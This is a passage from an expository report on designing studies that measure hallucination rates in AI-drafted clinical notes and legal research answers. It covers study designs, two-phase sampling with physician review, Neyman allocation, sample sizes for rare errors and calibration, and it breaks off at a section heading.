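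The Dutch clinicians gave the two kinds of summary similar scores for correctness, with a median of 5 out of 5 for both, so their trust in the two differed more than their correctness ratings did. They found the AI-written summaries less complete. The median doesn't show how bad the worst summaries were, and the reviewers rejected nine of the AI-written ones (3.1%).

An AI draft can also help a clinician write a better note, even if the clinician's review makes the draft slightly worse in some respects. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a test in which six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote notes for 50 cases with and without AI drafts. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the AI-assisted notes scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for the manual notes. For completeness, the AI-assisted notes scored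 4.23, above the manual notes (4.03) but below the raw drafts (4.34). The physicians had apparently removed some information that the reviewers wanted. The formula for surviving errors leaves out errors and omissions that clinicians introduce, so a full count would have to add them.

| Study | AI text | Clinicians' text | Result for AI and for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Unedited drafts | Original summaries | Harm score of 3 or more: 26.2% and 45.1% |
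| Netherlands | Unedited drafts | Original summaries | Trusted by both reviewers: 85.3% and 95.5% |
| NYU Langone | Drafts edited by residents | Originals edited by residents | Rated freer of false statements: 9.5% and 26% |
| South Korea | Drafts edited by physicians | Manual notes | Correctness: 4.38 and 4.20 out of 5 |
| Paediatric trial | Drafts edited by clinicians | Template-based documents | Records with a seriously consequential discrepancy: 0 of 58 and 0 of 59 |

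Only the last two studies compare reviewed AI drafts with notes that clinicians produced in their usual way, and the Korean physicians worked in a simulated record system. The London and Dutch studies assessed uncorrected AI drafts, so they may underestimate what the AI and a clinician could achieve together. At NYU Langone, the physician-written summaries had an extra round of editing that they would not normally get.

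False statements seem to be a particular weakness of AI summaries. Subramanian and Rosner write that other recent studies have also found more of them in AI-written discharge summaries than in clinicians' own. They cite *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), in which 22 attending physicians compared the two for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. But in the London study, AI summaries scored higher for both accuracy and completeness. The comparison depends on the product and the hospital, and a vendor's hallucination rate doesn't measure how often clinicians make false statements in their own summaries.

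### Why better drafts may get less careful readers

At the rates Asgari and colleagues measured, about one visit note in three contains an unsupported sentence, so clinicians have frequent reminders to check. If a newer model made such errors in only one note in 70, a clinician could sign dozens of notes in a row without finding one. Checking every sentence would seem like a waste of time, and the clinician might well start to skim.

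Suppose 1,000 drafts from an old model contain 100 errors, and a new model reduces this to 10. The effect on signed notes depends on how careful clinicians were before and how much they relax:

| | Missed with old model | Missed with new model | Surviving errors, old | Surviving errors, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians stay as careful | 30% | 30% | 30 | 3 |
| Moderately careful clinicians relax | 30% | 60% | 30 | 6 |
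| Very careful clinicians relax | 5% | 60% | 5 | 6 |

Less careful reading cancels out the improvement only in the last row. If clinicians already miss 30% of errors, the share missed can rise by a factor of 3.3 at most, so a tenfold reduction in errors generated always leaves fewer in the signed notes. Less careful reading is therefore most dangerous for the errors that clinicians now catch well. If clinicians in the paediatric trial had stopped checking altogether, the number of unsupported additions left would have risen from 4 to 22, while the number of wrong expansions would have risen only from 16 to 22.

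Clinicians could also miss a larger share of errors without becoming less vigilant. If a new model no longer invents drugs but still confuses the dates of two operations, the remaining errors will be harder to spot.

The studies above do not show how large either effect is. NYU Langone's residents edited summaries in a short exercise, and the paediatric trial did not vary how often the drafts were wrong. To measure the loss of vigilance, researchers would have to give clinicians drafts with the same kinds of error at different frequencies. Subramanian and Rosner call for longer studies at several hospitals, partly to learn whether sustained use makes clinicians complacent or leads them to copy the AI's mistakes. Griot and colleagues found that voluntary feedback also falls once a tool becomes routine, so complaints are a poor substitute for such studies.

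## Which study designs would give a rate worth trusting?

A hospital that wants to know how many errors reach its signed notes needs a different study from a hospital choosing between two products. Researchers can use five main designs.

| Design | What it estimates | Biases it removes | Biases that remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Error rate on a fixed set of items | Differences between the cases given to each model | Case mix, contamination, missing parts of the product | Computing time |
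| Retrospective run on local records | Rate in drafts for past local patients | Another hospital's case mix, most contamination | Choice of records, tuning on the test cases, tidied data | Weeks, plus physicians' reading time |
| Silent trial | Rate in drafts from the live system | Differences in software, data feeds and timing | No information about users | Months, plus reading time |
| Audit of routine use | Rates in drafts and in signed notes | Unrealistic users | No comparison with care without the product | Reading time, repeated after updates |
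| Randomized trial | Difference the product makes to notes or patients | Differences between clinicians who choose the product and those who don't | Too few cases to detect rare harms | Often a year or more |

Someone has to label the errors in every design, so a poor checker or a biased sample of outputs can make the measured rate unreliable.

### From benchmarks to local records

Benchmarks are an inexpensive way to shortlist products, but *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the choices that make them practical also hide the behaviour that matters most in triage. An examination question that supplies all the facts can expose an obviously wrong answer. The greater danger in a clinic may be a plausible answer that is accepted before anyone has ruled out a serious cause.

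Running the product on a hospital's old records gets much closer to the local case mix, but the result depends on which answers people check. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automated grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers as wrong, an error rate of 4.7%. An oncologist reviewed those 78, along with 38 pairs in which rewording the question had turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The oncologist saw them in random order and without the reference labels, which is good practice. But nobody reviewed the answers that the grader had accepted under both wordings. If the grader was wrong about 2% of the 1,586 answers it marked as correct, about 32 more errors would raise the rate to 6.6%.

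Developers can also tune a product on the cases they use to test it. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report* describes a tool that drafts requests for insurers to approve expensive medicines. When the tool's output did not match the expected answer, the team refined the prompt, added source data if necessary, and tested the same case again. The final scores of 98% to 100% show that the team fixed most of the errors it found. The error rate on new patients could easily be higher, and measuring it would require new cases.

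The same report says that two physicians validated 8,924 outputs of a handover tool for intensive care. That number is 97 cases multiplied by 23 measures and four runs, so the effective sample for predicting performance on new patients is much closer to 97. Another Duke tool summarizes patients' social needs, such as housing. Physicians and social workers graded ten of its finished summaries, and it then wrote notes for 13,491 hospitalizations in four months. Duke tested its surgical documentation tool more thoroughly, with five surgeons reviewing its checklists for 100 new surgical plans over three months.

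Old records are particularly useful for comparing two versions of a product, because both can process the same cases. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a model on 213 prescriptions with and without extra drug information. The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions without the information and 10 with it. Hallucinations occurred only without the information on 33 prescriptions, and only with it on one. Case mix cannot explain this difference, although a hospital with more complicated prescriptions might see higher rates for both versions.

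### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. This can reveal failures that a test on existing data misses. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested an image classifier they had built to predict from ultrasound which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC (the chance that it would score a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't) was 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than a coin toss, and at the team's chosen threshold it classified every kidney as needing surgery.

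The team first suspected that the cause was younger patients and more affected right kidneys, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Most of the problem came from the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and a retrained model scored 0.91 to 0.92 in another silent trial. A language model would probably not fail in this exact way, but it could misread a medication list that the live record system formats differently from the test files.

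Testing on live cases also prevents researchers from using information that would not have been available at the time. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a medical record, warns that researchers sometimes exclude patients from a retrospective set because of later events. A hospital might also test a summarizer on completed charts, although the live product would have to write its draft before the last laboratory results arrived.

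*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked outputs against the clinical truth on site, which is the step that matters most for a hallucination rate. Those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials have no formal guidelines and that an international collaboration, Project CANAIRI, is developing some. The project's own paper, *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), calls the shortage of local evidence on performance and safety a major gap. A July 2026 review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire AI systems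 in routine practice.

*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found that silent evaluations of hospital systems that predict patient deterioration lasted 4.4 months on average, and small clinical trials lasted 10.1 months. A silent trial of a summarizer could be shorter, because physicians can compare a summary with the chart immediately instead of waiting to see what happens to the patient. The hospital could also test an LLM judge in the same trial, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends doing before a judge influences care.

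A silent trial suits products that generate text automatically, such as scribes and overnight summaries. It works less well for a chatbot, because the conversation depends on what the user asks after reading each answer. A silent trial also can't show whether clinicians would have corrected the errors.

### Audits of routine use and randomized trials

The Kenyan study described earlier is a good example of an audit. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports hallucinations in 3.4% of encounters (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%). Most were wrongly expanded acronyms or drug names. Harmful recommendations were more than twice as common, at 7.8%. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, the most common kind was inappropriate medication, followed by failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis. Clinics that asked only for a hallucination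 rate would have missed many of these harmful recommendations.

The audit also found that in 118 encounters the tool had helped remove all the risk in the clinicians' initial notes. Follow-up found no harm to patients from the bad advice. But without a comparison group, the audit could not show whether patients were better off overall with the tool.

That question calls for a randomized trial. *Comparative accuracy*, a paper on evaluating new diagnostic tests, recommends one when two tests interfere with each other or when researchers want to study practitioners' actions or patients' outcomes. AI drafts and ordinary notes interfere because a clinician who has read the draft cannot then write an independent note about the same patient. Randomizing whole clinics, one of the designs in *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities*, would also stop clinicians from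 switching between the two methods and carrying habits from one to the other.

A hospital can't run a randomized trial after every software update. A reasonable plan would be to use old records to choose a version, run a silent trial before release, and audit the product once clinicians are using it. The study below works for both the silent trial and the audit.

### Defining the rate and drawing the cases

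Irwig, Bossuyt and colleagues (2009), in *Designing studies to ensure that estimates of test accuracy will travel*, return to a problem that the same five researchers had discussed in the BMJ in 2002. A test's accuracy may differ between two hospitals because their patients differ, or only because the two studies used different methods. They list six questions to settle before designing a study. Adapted to hallucinations, the questions are:

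1. What counts as an error, and what is the reference standard?
2. Does the hospital want an overall rate, or the chance that a particular note contains an error?
3. Which patients and which clinical task does the study cover?
4. Will the product replace something clinicians do now, or add to it?
5. How closely will the study examine differences between types of case?
6. How closely will it examine whether the rate holds at other sites?

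Irwig and colleagues recommend including varied populations so that researchers can see where accuracy changes, and warn that this requires larger studies than usual.

A hospital should begin by writing down all six parts of the rate it wants to measure: system, users, cases, unit, kind of error and period. If it waits until the results are in, it can choose whichever unit or definition gives the most convenient number. A reader should look for a protocol that names all six parts and is dated before the first result.

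Studies often test several kinds of change at once, which makes a difference in results hard to explain. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* examined 90 papers from 2021 on models that predict outcomes. When one of these papers tested three or four kinds of transfer, such as to a new site and a later period, the tests always overlapped. If a hospital tests version 3 at one site in spring and version 4 at another in autumn, it won't know whether the site, the season or the version caused a difference. Running the same version at both sites in the same months would rule out the version and the season.

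The next step is to draw cases from the live system's log, consecutively or at random. This prevents staff from picking clear, tidy cases and gives the study the hospital's own case mix. Usher-Smith and colleagues also recommend that researchers describe the range of disease severity among their participants, so that readers can judge how far the results apply to their own patients. For a summarizer, the equivalent would be to report chart length, the number of medicines and the share of visits with an interpreter.

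The log must include failed and abandoned outputs. If the system times out on the longest charts, or clinicians delete the worst drafts and start again, a study of finished notes will make the product look better than it is. The hospital should count failures such as time-outs separately, because they are not hallucinations. Deleted drafts should stay in the sample for the draft rate. Unused drafts can be numerous, as in the Stanford pilot.

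A reader should be able to follow the numbers from every case in the log to the cases in the final analysis. In their study of user feedback, for example, Unell and colleagues started with 1,196 rated interactions and ended with 878, and they give the number removed for each reason, such as missing information about the user's role.

The hospital should save each draft exactly as the clinician saw it, the signed note, and the version of every system component. A single sample can then give both the rate of errors in the drafts and the rate of errors that remain in the signed notes.

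### Flagging, sampling and reading

The hospital then runs a cheap checker on every output and has physicians review random samples of the flagged and unflagged outputs, each drawn at a known rate. This design, called two-phase sampling, prevents verification bias as long as the hospital weights the results to account for those rates.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows why the unflagged outputs matter, using job advertisements instead of medical notes. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs, so checking only the flagged postings would have made it look very accurate, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed jobs were often better paid, because better-paid remote jobs tended to have long advertisements that mentioned remote work only once. A checker could easily miss hallucinations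 in long summaries for a similar reason.

This method does not need a very good checker. A poor one makes the result less precise, but random sampling keeps it from being systematically wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped models' answers to examination questions by the models' stated confidence. The models were often overconfident, but random samples from each group, weighted by the group's size, still gave an almost unbiased estimate of GPT-5.5's true accuracy of 80.54%.

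The report should state the fraction sampled from each group, how the hospital drew the list, and how many sampled outputs nobody read. Suppose the hospital samples 900 of 9,000 unflagged summaries, and physicians read 855 of them and find 17 errors. Depending on how many of the 45 unread summaries contain errors, the sample could have anywhere from 17 to 62. If the 1,000 flagged summaries contain 300 errors, the overall rate for all 10,000 could be anywhere from 4.7% to 9.2%, before allowing for chance. The true rate is probably near the lower end, but a few dozen unread summaries can matter if they come from the hardest charts.

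Two physicians independently review each sampled output against the full record, without knowing whether the checker flagged the output. Giving every output the same thorough review prevents differential verification, and hiding the flags prevents the checker from influencing its own reference standard. Farahat found some evidence for hiding such information. A reader's classifications of jobs as remote tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden, although the difference could have been due to chance.

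The physicians should receive flagged and unflagged outputs in mixed order. Ideally, they should read the chart before the draft, so that the draft does not shape what they notice. Readers of the study should check who the physicians were, what they could see, and whether any had cared for the patients or helped build the product.

The hospital also needs a written rule for disagreements before the reading starts. Suppose that, after weighting, both physicians find an error in 3.5% of summaries and only one finds an error in another 2.5%. The hospital would report 3.5% if both must agree, or 6% if one is enough. Having a third physician settle each disagreement would probably give a figure in between. Any of these rules can be reasonable, but if the hospital chooses one after the reading, it can pick the rule that gives the rate it prefers.

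The report should include how often the physicians disagreed before anyone resolved the disagreements. In the study of 213 prescriptions, the physicians' agreement had a kappa of 0.86 without the extra drug information and 0.81 with it, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both values are good, but a definition of hallucination that includes subtle changes of meaning would probably lead to more disagreement.

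### Reporting the result

At the hypothetical hospital with 10,000 summaries, physicians read half of the 1,000 flagged ones and a tenth of the 9,000 unflagged.

| Case type | Summaries | Errors among flagged summaries read | Errors among unflagged summaries read | Estimated errors | Rate (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4,000 | 5 of 100 | 1 of 380 | 20 | 0.5% (0–1.0%) |
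| Complex | 4,000 | 50 of 175 | 6 of 365 | 160 | 4.0% (2.8–5.2%) |
| Poorly documented | 2,000 | 95 of 225 | 11 of 155 | 300 | 15.0% (11.8–18.2%) |
| **All** | **10,000** | **150 of 500** | **18 of 900** | **480** | **4.8% (4.0–5.6%)** |

Each flagged summary with an error counts twice, and each unflagged summary with an error counts ten times. Without these weights, the hospital would report 168 errors in 1,400 summaries, or 12%, which is two and a half times the estimated rate. Readers who are given only the number of errors and the number of summaries read cannot tell whether the hospital weighted its rate.

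Separate rates for each case type let another hospital weight them by its own case mix. They also show where the evidence is thin. Half of the estimated errors in routine cases come from a single unflagged summary, and the usual confidence interval formula is unreliable with so few events. A method designed for rare events would put the upper end of the interval nearer 1.7% than 1.0%.

The hospital should also report rates separately by severity and by site. A product with a rate of 4.8% may be acceptable if nearly all the errors are trivial, and two sites with rates of 2% and 8% should not have to rely on their average.

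### What current standards require

Several published checklists cover how to write up such a study, but most only specify what to report, so a study can comply fully and still have a weak design. For example, *STARD 2015*, by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, requires reports of diagnostic studies to state whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. A study that used a convenience series meets this requirement by saying so.

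| Standard | Purpose | Useful for a hallucination study | What it leaves open for free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting diagnostic studies of AI | How researchers chose cases, the AI system, the reference standard | How to divide a note into units and count several errors in one output |
| QUADAS-2 (2011) | Judging the risk of bias in diagnostic studies | Whether every case received the same reference standard and entered the analysis | Units, severity, changes of software version |
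| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Reporting studies of language models | Model version, prompts, who assessed the text and how well they agreed | Which outputs to check, and how to weight them |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting early use of AI in live care | Errors and malfunctions, their causes and effects on care | How to find errors that no user noticed |

QUADAS-2 comes closest to covering the right questions about verification, although it is a tool for reviewing studies of diagnostic tests. In 2021, researchers announced plans for an AI version, QUADAS-AI. QUADAS-2 assesses each source of bias separately, which helps readers find the weak point in an otherwise careful study. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* applies it to a study of faecal calprotectin, a stool test for bowel inflammation. The study had a low risk of bias in how researchers performed the test but a high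 risk in the reference standard, which probably did not identify the disease correctly. A hallucination study could have the same problem if it carefully compared every summary with an incomplete chart.

Reviewers using QUADAS-2 must also judge whether the reference standard defines the condition they care about. *Developing a framework for assessing the applicability of the target condition* calls such judgments essential but often challenging. A hallucination study, for example, might correctly count every sentence the transcript doesn't literally support, when the hospital only wants to know about those that could change treatment.

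Regulators do not fill these gaps. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative tasks and some record-keeping from the definition of a medical device, so hospitals can buy many note-writing products that the Food and Drug Administration has not reviewed. When a product does count as a device, the manufacturer has most of the duties. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they do not have to measure an error rate on their own patients.

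FDA authorization is also weak evidence of how a product performs in practice. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 authorized AI devices, and links to registered prospective trials for only 2.5%.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also places most duties on manufacturers, but the National Health Service (NHS) asks more of hospitals. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes refers hospitals to DCB0160, a safety standard that requires an organization introducing health software to keep a hazard log and write a safety case. A hospital would normally list hallucinations in that log, but the standard doesn't specify how many notes to check or how to choose them.

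### The same design in a law firm

Lawyers face a similar problem when they use AI to find cases and statutes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools that vendors had advertised as avoiding hallucinations. They wrote 202 questions, registered them before the test, and scored the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it.

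| Tool, as tested in 2024 | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

These rates are historical, because vendors have since changed the models and the products. The study was unusually careful for its time. The researchers registered their questions, which kept them from dropping any that gave inconvenient results, and they scored the answers by hand, which caught citations to real cases that did not support the answer.

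The researchers chose the questions, and registering them does not make them representative. Some contained a false premise, such as a claim that a judge had dissented in a case when she had not. Such questions help find weaknesses, but a law firm would need to know how often its own lawyers ask questions with false premises. The rates also describe answers before a lawyer has checked them, so they don't measure how many errors reach a court.

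Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a newer comparison of legal research tools in October 2025. The AI products scored higher overall than a group of lawyers, but the scores covered more than accuracy, so they are not hallucination rates. Participation was also voluntary, so vendors that expected to do badly could stay out, and several of the largest vendors did not take part.

A law firm could use the hospital's design. It would draw random questions from its own log, run a checker on every answer, and send samples of flagged and unflagged answers to two lawyers with full access to a legal database. Case types might include settled law, recent changes and questions that involve several jurisdictions. The lawyers would have to judge each answer by the law in force when the tool gave it, because a later ruling can make a correct answer wrong.

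### Privacy, physicians' time and vendors

Privacy rules can prevent the people studying a system from reading its outputs. To protect patients' anonymity, Griot and colleagues classified conversations at their Brussels hospital using only the user's first message and the conversation's title. They could tell what people used the assistant for, but not whether its answers were right.

It would be better to run the product on the original records than to remove names and dates first, because a model may fill the gaps with invented details, as GPT-4 did in the San Francisco study of discharge summaries. The hospital's own physicians could review the output inside its secure systems, and the hospital could publish only the counts. An ethics board may not consider this human subjects research. The board that reviewed the study by Unell and colleagues did not, although the team could not release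 its data.

Physicians' time is a bigger obstacle. At 10 minutes per summary, the figure from Wisconsin, two physicians reading 1,400 summaries would need about 470 hours in total. Twenty physicians could share the work at about 23 hours each, but reading long charts in full would take longer. If the second physician read only a random fifth of the summaries, the total would fall to 280 hours. The hospital would have a less reliable reference standard, but could still estimate how often physicians disagree.

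An LLM judge may not save as much of this time as a hospital expects. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to difficult text questions, which gave 56 pairs. The judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed, compared with labelling a random sample, in only six pairs. It would not have done so in any pair when the questions included images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time about GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels. These figures apply to correcting the judge's own rate, so a judge could still help decide which summaries to sample more heavily.

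Some vendors restrict access to their products or logs. Thomson Reuters gave Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's AI research tool only after they had released a first version of their paper, in which they tested a different Thomson Reuters product. Before signing a contract, a hospital has more bargaining power than an outside researcher. The Health AI Partnership, a network of healthcare organizations that includes Duke, has published a list of what vendors should disclose, including performance, data retention and responsibility for maintenance, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation.

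For a hallucination study, the hospital's contract with the vendor should let it keep every draft, be told of each version change, and publish its results without the vendor's approval. If the vendor refuses to share its logs, the hospital may still be able to save each draft when it arrives in the medical record. This would miss drafts that failed before reaching the record, so the hospital should report how many visits have no draft.

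## How many outputs must be checked, and how long does the answer hold?

In the study recommended above, physicians read 1,400 summaries and estimated that 4.8% contained an error. A hospital also wants to know how often errors are serious enough to injure a patient. Such errors may occur once in thousands of summaries, and 1,400 are too few to measure their rate.

### When the checks find nothing

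Suppose physicians check n outputs and find no serious errors. If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table adds the reading time at 10 minutes per output.

| Outputs checked, none with a serious error | Rates excluded | Physicians' time |
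|---|---|---|
| 58 | Above 5% | 10 hours |
| 300 | Above 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 hours |

The first row is the paediatric trial, which had 58 AI-assisted records. The last row would take one physician about three years.

If the physicians find one serious error, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and 300 outputs rule out only rates above 1.6%. A product with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 300 outputs without a serious error. The rule also assumes that physicians notice every serious error. If they miss a fifth of them, finding none in 300 outputs rules out only rates above 1.25%.

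*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a more feasible evaluation. In a two-month pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They found significant errors in 19, or 5.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. A few of the errors could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, but 356 notes are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

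### Sixty units from one summary

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors in the same summary often cluster. Researchers evaluating Epic's summaries ran their detector on 40,452 factual units, but these came from only 671 summaries, about 60 in each.

The within-summary correlation measures how strongly errors cluster. At 0, an error in one unit has no bearing on the others, and at 1, all the units in a summary are right or wrong together. Suppose the correlation is 0.05. If the detector flags one unit, any other unit in that summary then has about a 16% chance of a flag, compared with 12% for units in general. This sounds harmless, but its effect grows with the number of units per summary:

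design effect = 1 + (units per summary − 1) × correlation = 1 + 59 × 0.05 ≈ 4

Dividing 40,452 by 4 gives an effective sample size of about 10,000 independent units.

| Within-summary correlation | Effective number of units | 95% margin around the flagged rate of 11.79% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,452 | ±0.3 points |
| 0.01 | About 25,000 | ±0.4 points |
| 0.05 | About 10,000 | ±0.6 points |
| 0.2 | About 3,100 | ±1.1 points |
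| 1 | 671 | ±2.4 points |

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, so a hospital has to estimate the correlation from its own outputs by measuring how much the share of flagged units varies between summaries. If the 60 units in each summary were independent, this share would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points by chance alone. A standard deviation of 8.3 points would imply a correlation of about 0.05.

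Outputs can be clustered at several levels, including by patient and by physician. The Epic study had more summaries than hospital encounters, so some summaries described the same patient. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians evaluated an average of about 11 notes each. If notes from the same physician had a correlation of 0.05, the 356 notes would provide about as much information as 230 independent ones.

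When errors cluster within summaries, checking a few units in many summaries gives a more precise estimate than checking every unit in a few. With a within-summary correlation of 0.05, 6,000 units from 100 summaries give about as much information as 1,500 independent units, while 6,000 units from 600 summaries give as much as about 4,100. However, the second plan requires physicians to read six times as many charts.

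### Dividing the checks

Hospitals tend to review little beyond what an automated checker flags. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) show in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* how much this can leave out. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease and a smaller model compare each claim in its answers with European guidelines. They ran the system three times with each of four methods of searching the guidelines.

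Masimov and colleagues audited all 606 claims that the checker had flagged in its first pass and found that 284 were real hallucinations. A physician then reviewed 100 of the claims the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors. Two of the five were the same wrong heart-rate threshold in different answers, a small example of clustering. After weighting, the team estimated that 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 95 to 963. The accepted claims therefore probably contained more errors than the flagged ones, and they accounted for nearly all the uncertainty about the total.

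Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of checks so as to make the overall estimate as precise as possible. Each group receives checks in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. For a yes-or-no label, the standard deviation is √(rate × (1 − rate)). For the hospital with 10,000 summaries:

| | Summaries | Error rate | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Share of checks |
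|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 30% | 0.458 | 458 | 27% |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 2% | 0.140 | 1,260 | 73% |

A single flagged summary is more informative than a single unflagged one, but there are nine times as many unflagged summaries, and a small mistake in their rate affects the total more. With 1,400 checks, the choice has these effects:

| Flagged summaries checked | Unflagged summaries checked | 95% margin around 4.8% |
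|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | ±1.21 points |
| 700 | 700 | ±0.92 points |
| 500 | 900 | ±0.83 points |
| 373 (Neyman) | 1,027 (Neyman) | ±0.81 points |
| 140 | 1,260 | ±0.95 points |

The recommended study's split of 500 and 900 is almost as good as the best possible split, so a hospital does not need to know the error rates exactly before it starts. Checking every flagged summary is much less efficient, though it may still be worthwhile if the hospital wants to correct the errors as well as count them. Masimov and colleagues also wanted to learn why their checker failed. If they had wanted only to estimate the total, Neyman allocation would have put about 89% of their 706 checks on accepted claims and roughly halved the margin of error.

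If serious errors are a tenth as common in both groups, the best split hardly changes, with 70% of checks going to unflagged summaries. But the estimate becomes much less useful, because the true rate is now 0.48% and the margin is about ±0.27 points, more than half the rate. Physicians would expect to find only two serious errors among the unflagged summaries they read, and would have about a 14% chance of finding none.

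If a hospital estimated the unflagged group's error rate as zero, it would give that group no checks. Choi and colleagues avoid this by checking a pilot sample of 10 outputs from each group and adding half an error and half a correct output to each group's count. If the pilot found no errors among 10 unflagged summaries, the hospital would plan the remaining checks using an error rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. With 3 errors among 10 flagged summaries, about 80% of the remaining checks would go to the unflagged group. This is close enough to the ideal 73%, and the hospital would use the pilot rate only for planning.

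If some checks take longer than others, the hospital should also divide each group's product by the square root of the time per check. Suppose flagged summaries take four times as long to check because the checker mostly flags patients with long charts. The unflagged group's share then rises from 73% to about 85%.

### Does checking get harder as models improve?

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that better models are harder to audit. Its theorems concern calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, 90% of them are right. A hospital would need to know how well calibrated a model is if it let physicians skip checking the summaries that the model rated as safe.

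Measuring calibration requires an accuracy estimate at each level of confidence, so the labels have to stretch further than they would for one overall rate. Wang proves that, apart from constants and a small correction, the best achievable error in the worst case is:

(L × error rate / number of labels)^(1/3)

L is the limit on how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Uncertainty about calibration shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for an ordinary error rate. For a model that gets 16% of MMLU's 14,042 questions wrong, Wang calculates that the uncertainty is at least 2.8 percentage points for calibration and 0.6 for accuracy.

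Wang also shows that no method can detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate with far fewer labels than 1 divided by that rate. For a model with a 1% error rate, that is about 100 labels, which would include one error on average.

The usual sample-size formula for a percentage, not these theorems, gives the number of checks needed to estimate a hallucination rate. To estimate a rate to within a quarter of its value, a hospital needs about 550 independent outputs at a rate of 10%, 6,100 at 1% and 61,000 at 0.1%. If the product's hallucination rate falls tenfold, the hospital needs about ten times as many checks for the same relative precision. Measuring calibration would take about a hundred times as many if the hospital wanted the uncertainty to shrink in line with the error rate.

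Wang concludes that, without true labels, a model's self-reported hallucination rates contain no information. This is a worst-case result because it allows any relationship between the model's confidence and the truth. It does not rule out using an LLM judge that physicians have tested on the hospital's own outputs.

Choi and colleagues showed with GPT-5.5's answers that even badly calibrated confidence can help to plan an audit. The benefit depends on how the auditor divides the human labels between bands of stated confidence. Choi's team simulated 5,000 audits with each method. The last column below converts their results for 200 labels into the number of labels that a plain random sample would need for the same precision.

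| How the 200 labels were divided | Typical error in the accuracy estimate | Equivalent plain random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Equally between bands | 4.56 points | 75 labels |
| In proportion to each band's size | 2.46 points | 260 labels |
| Neyman, using the true accuracies | 2.41 points | 270 labels |

Dividing the labels equally across the confidence bands was much worse than ignoring confidence, because it used many labels on bands with few answers. Proportional allocation saved almost a quarter of the labels, and Neyman allocation added little to that saving. The Neyman result is also a best case, because it uses the true accuracies, which an auditor would not know in advance.

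A hospital might save less. The questions had known answers, so the simulated labels contained no human mistakes. Each answer also had a single confidence score, and a summary with 60 facts has no obvious equivalent. The hospital could instead group summaries by chart length or by the checker's score. The groups would only need to differ in error rate.

### What ends an estimate's validity

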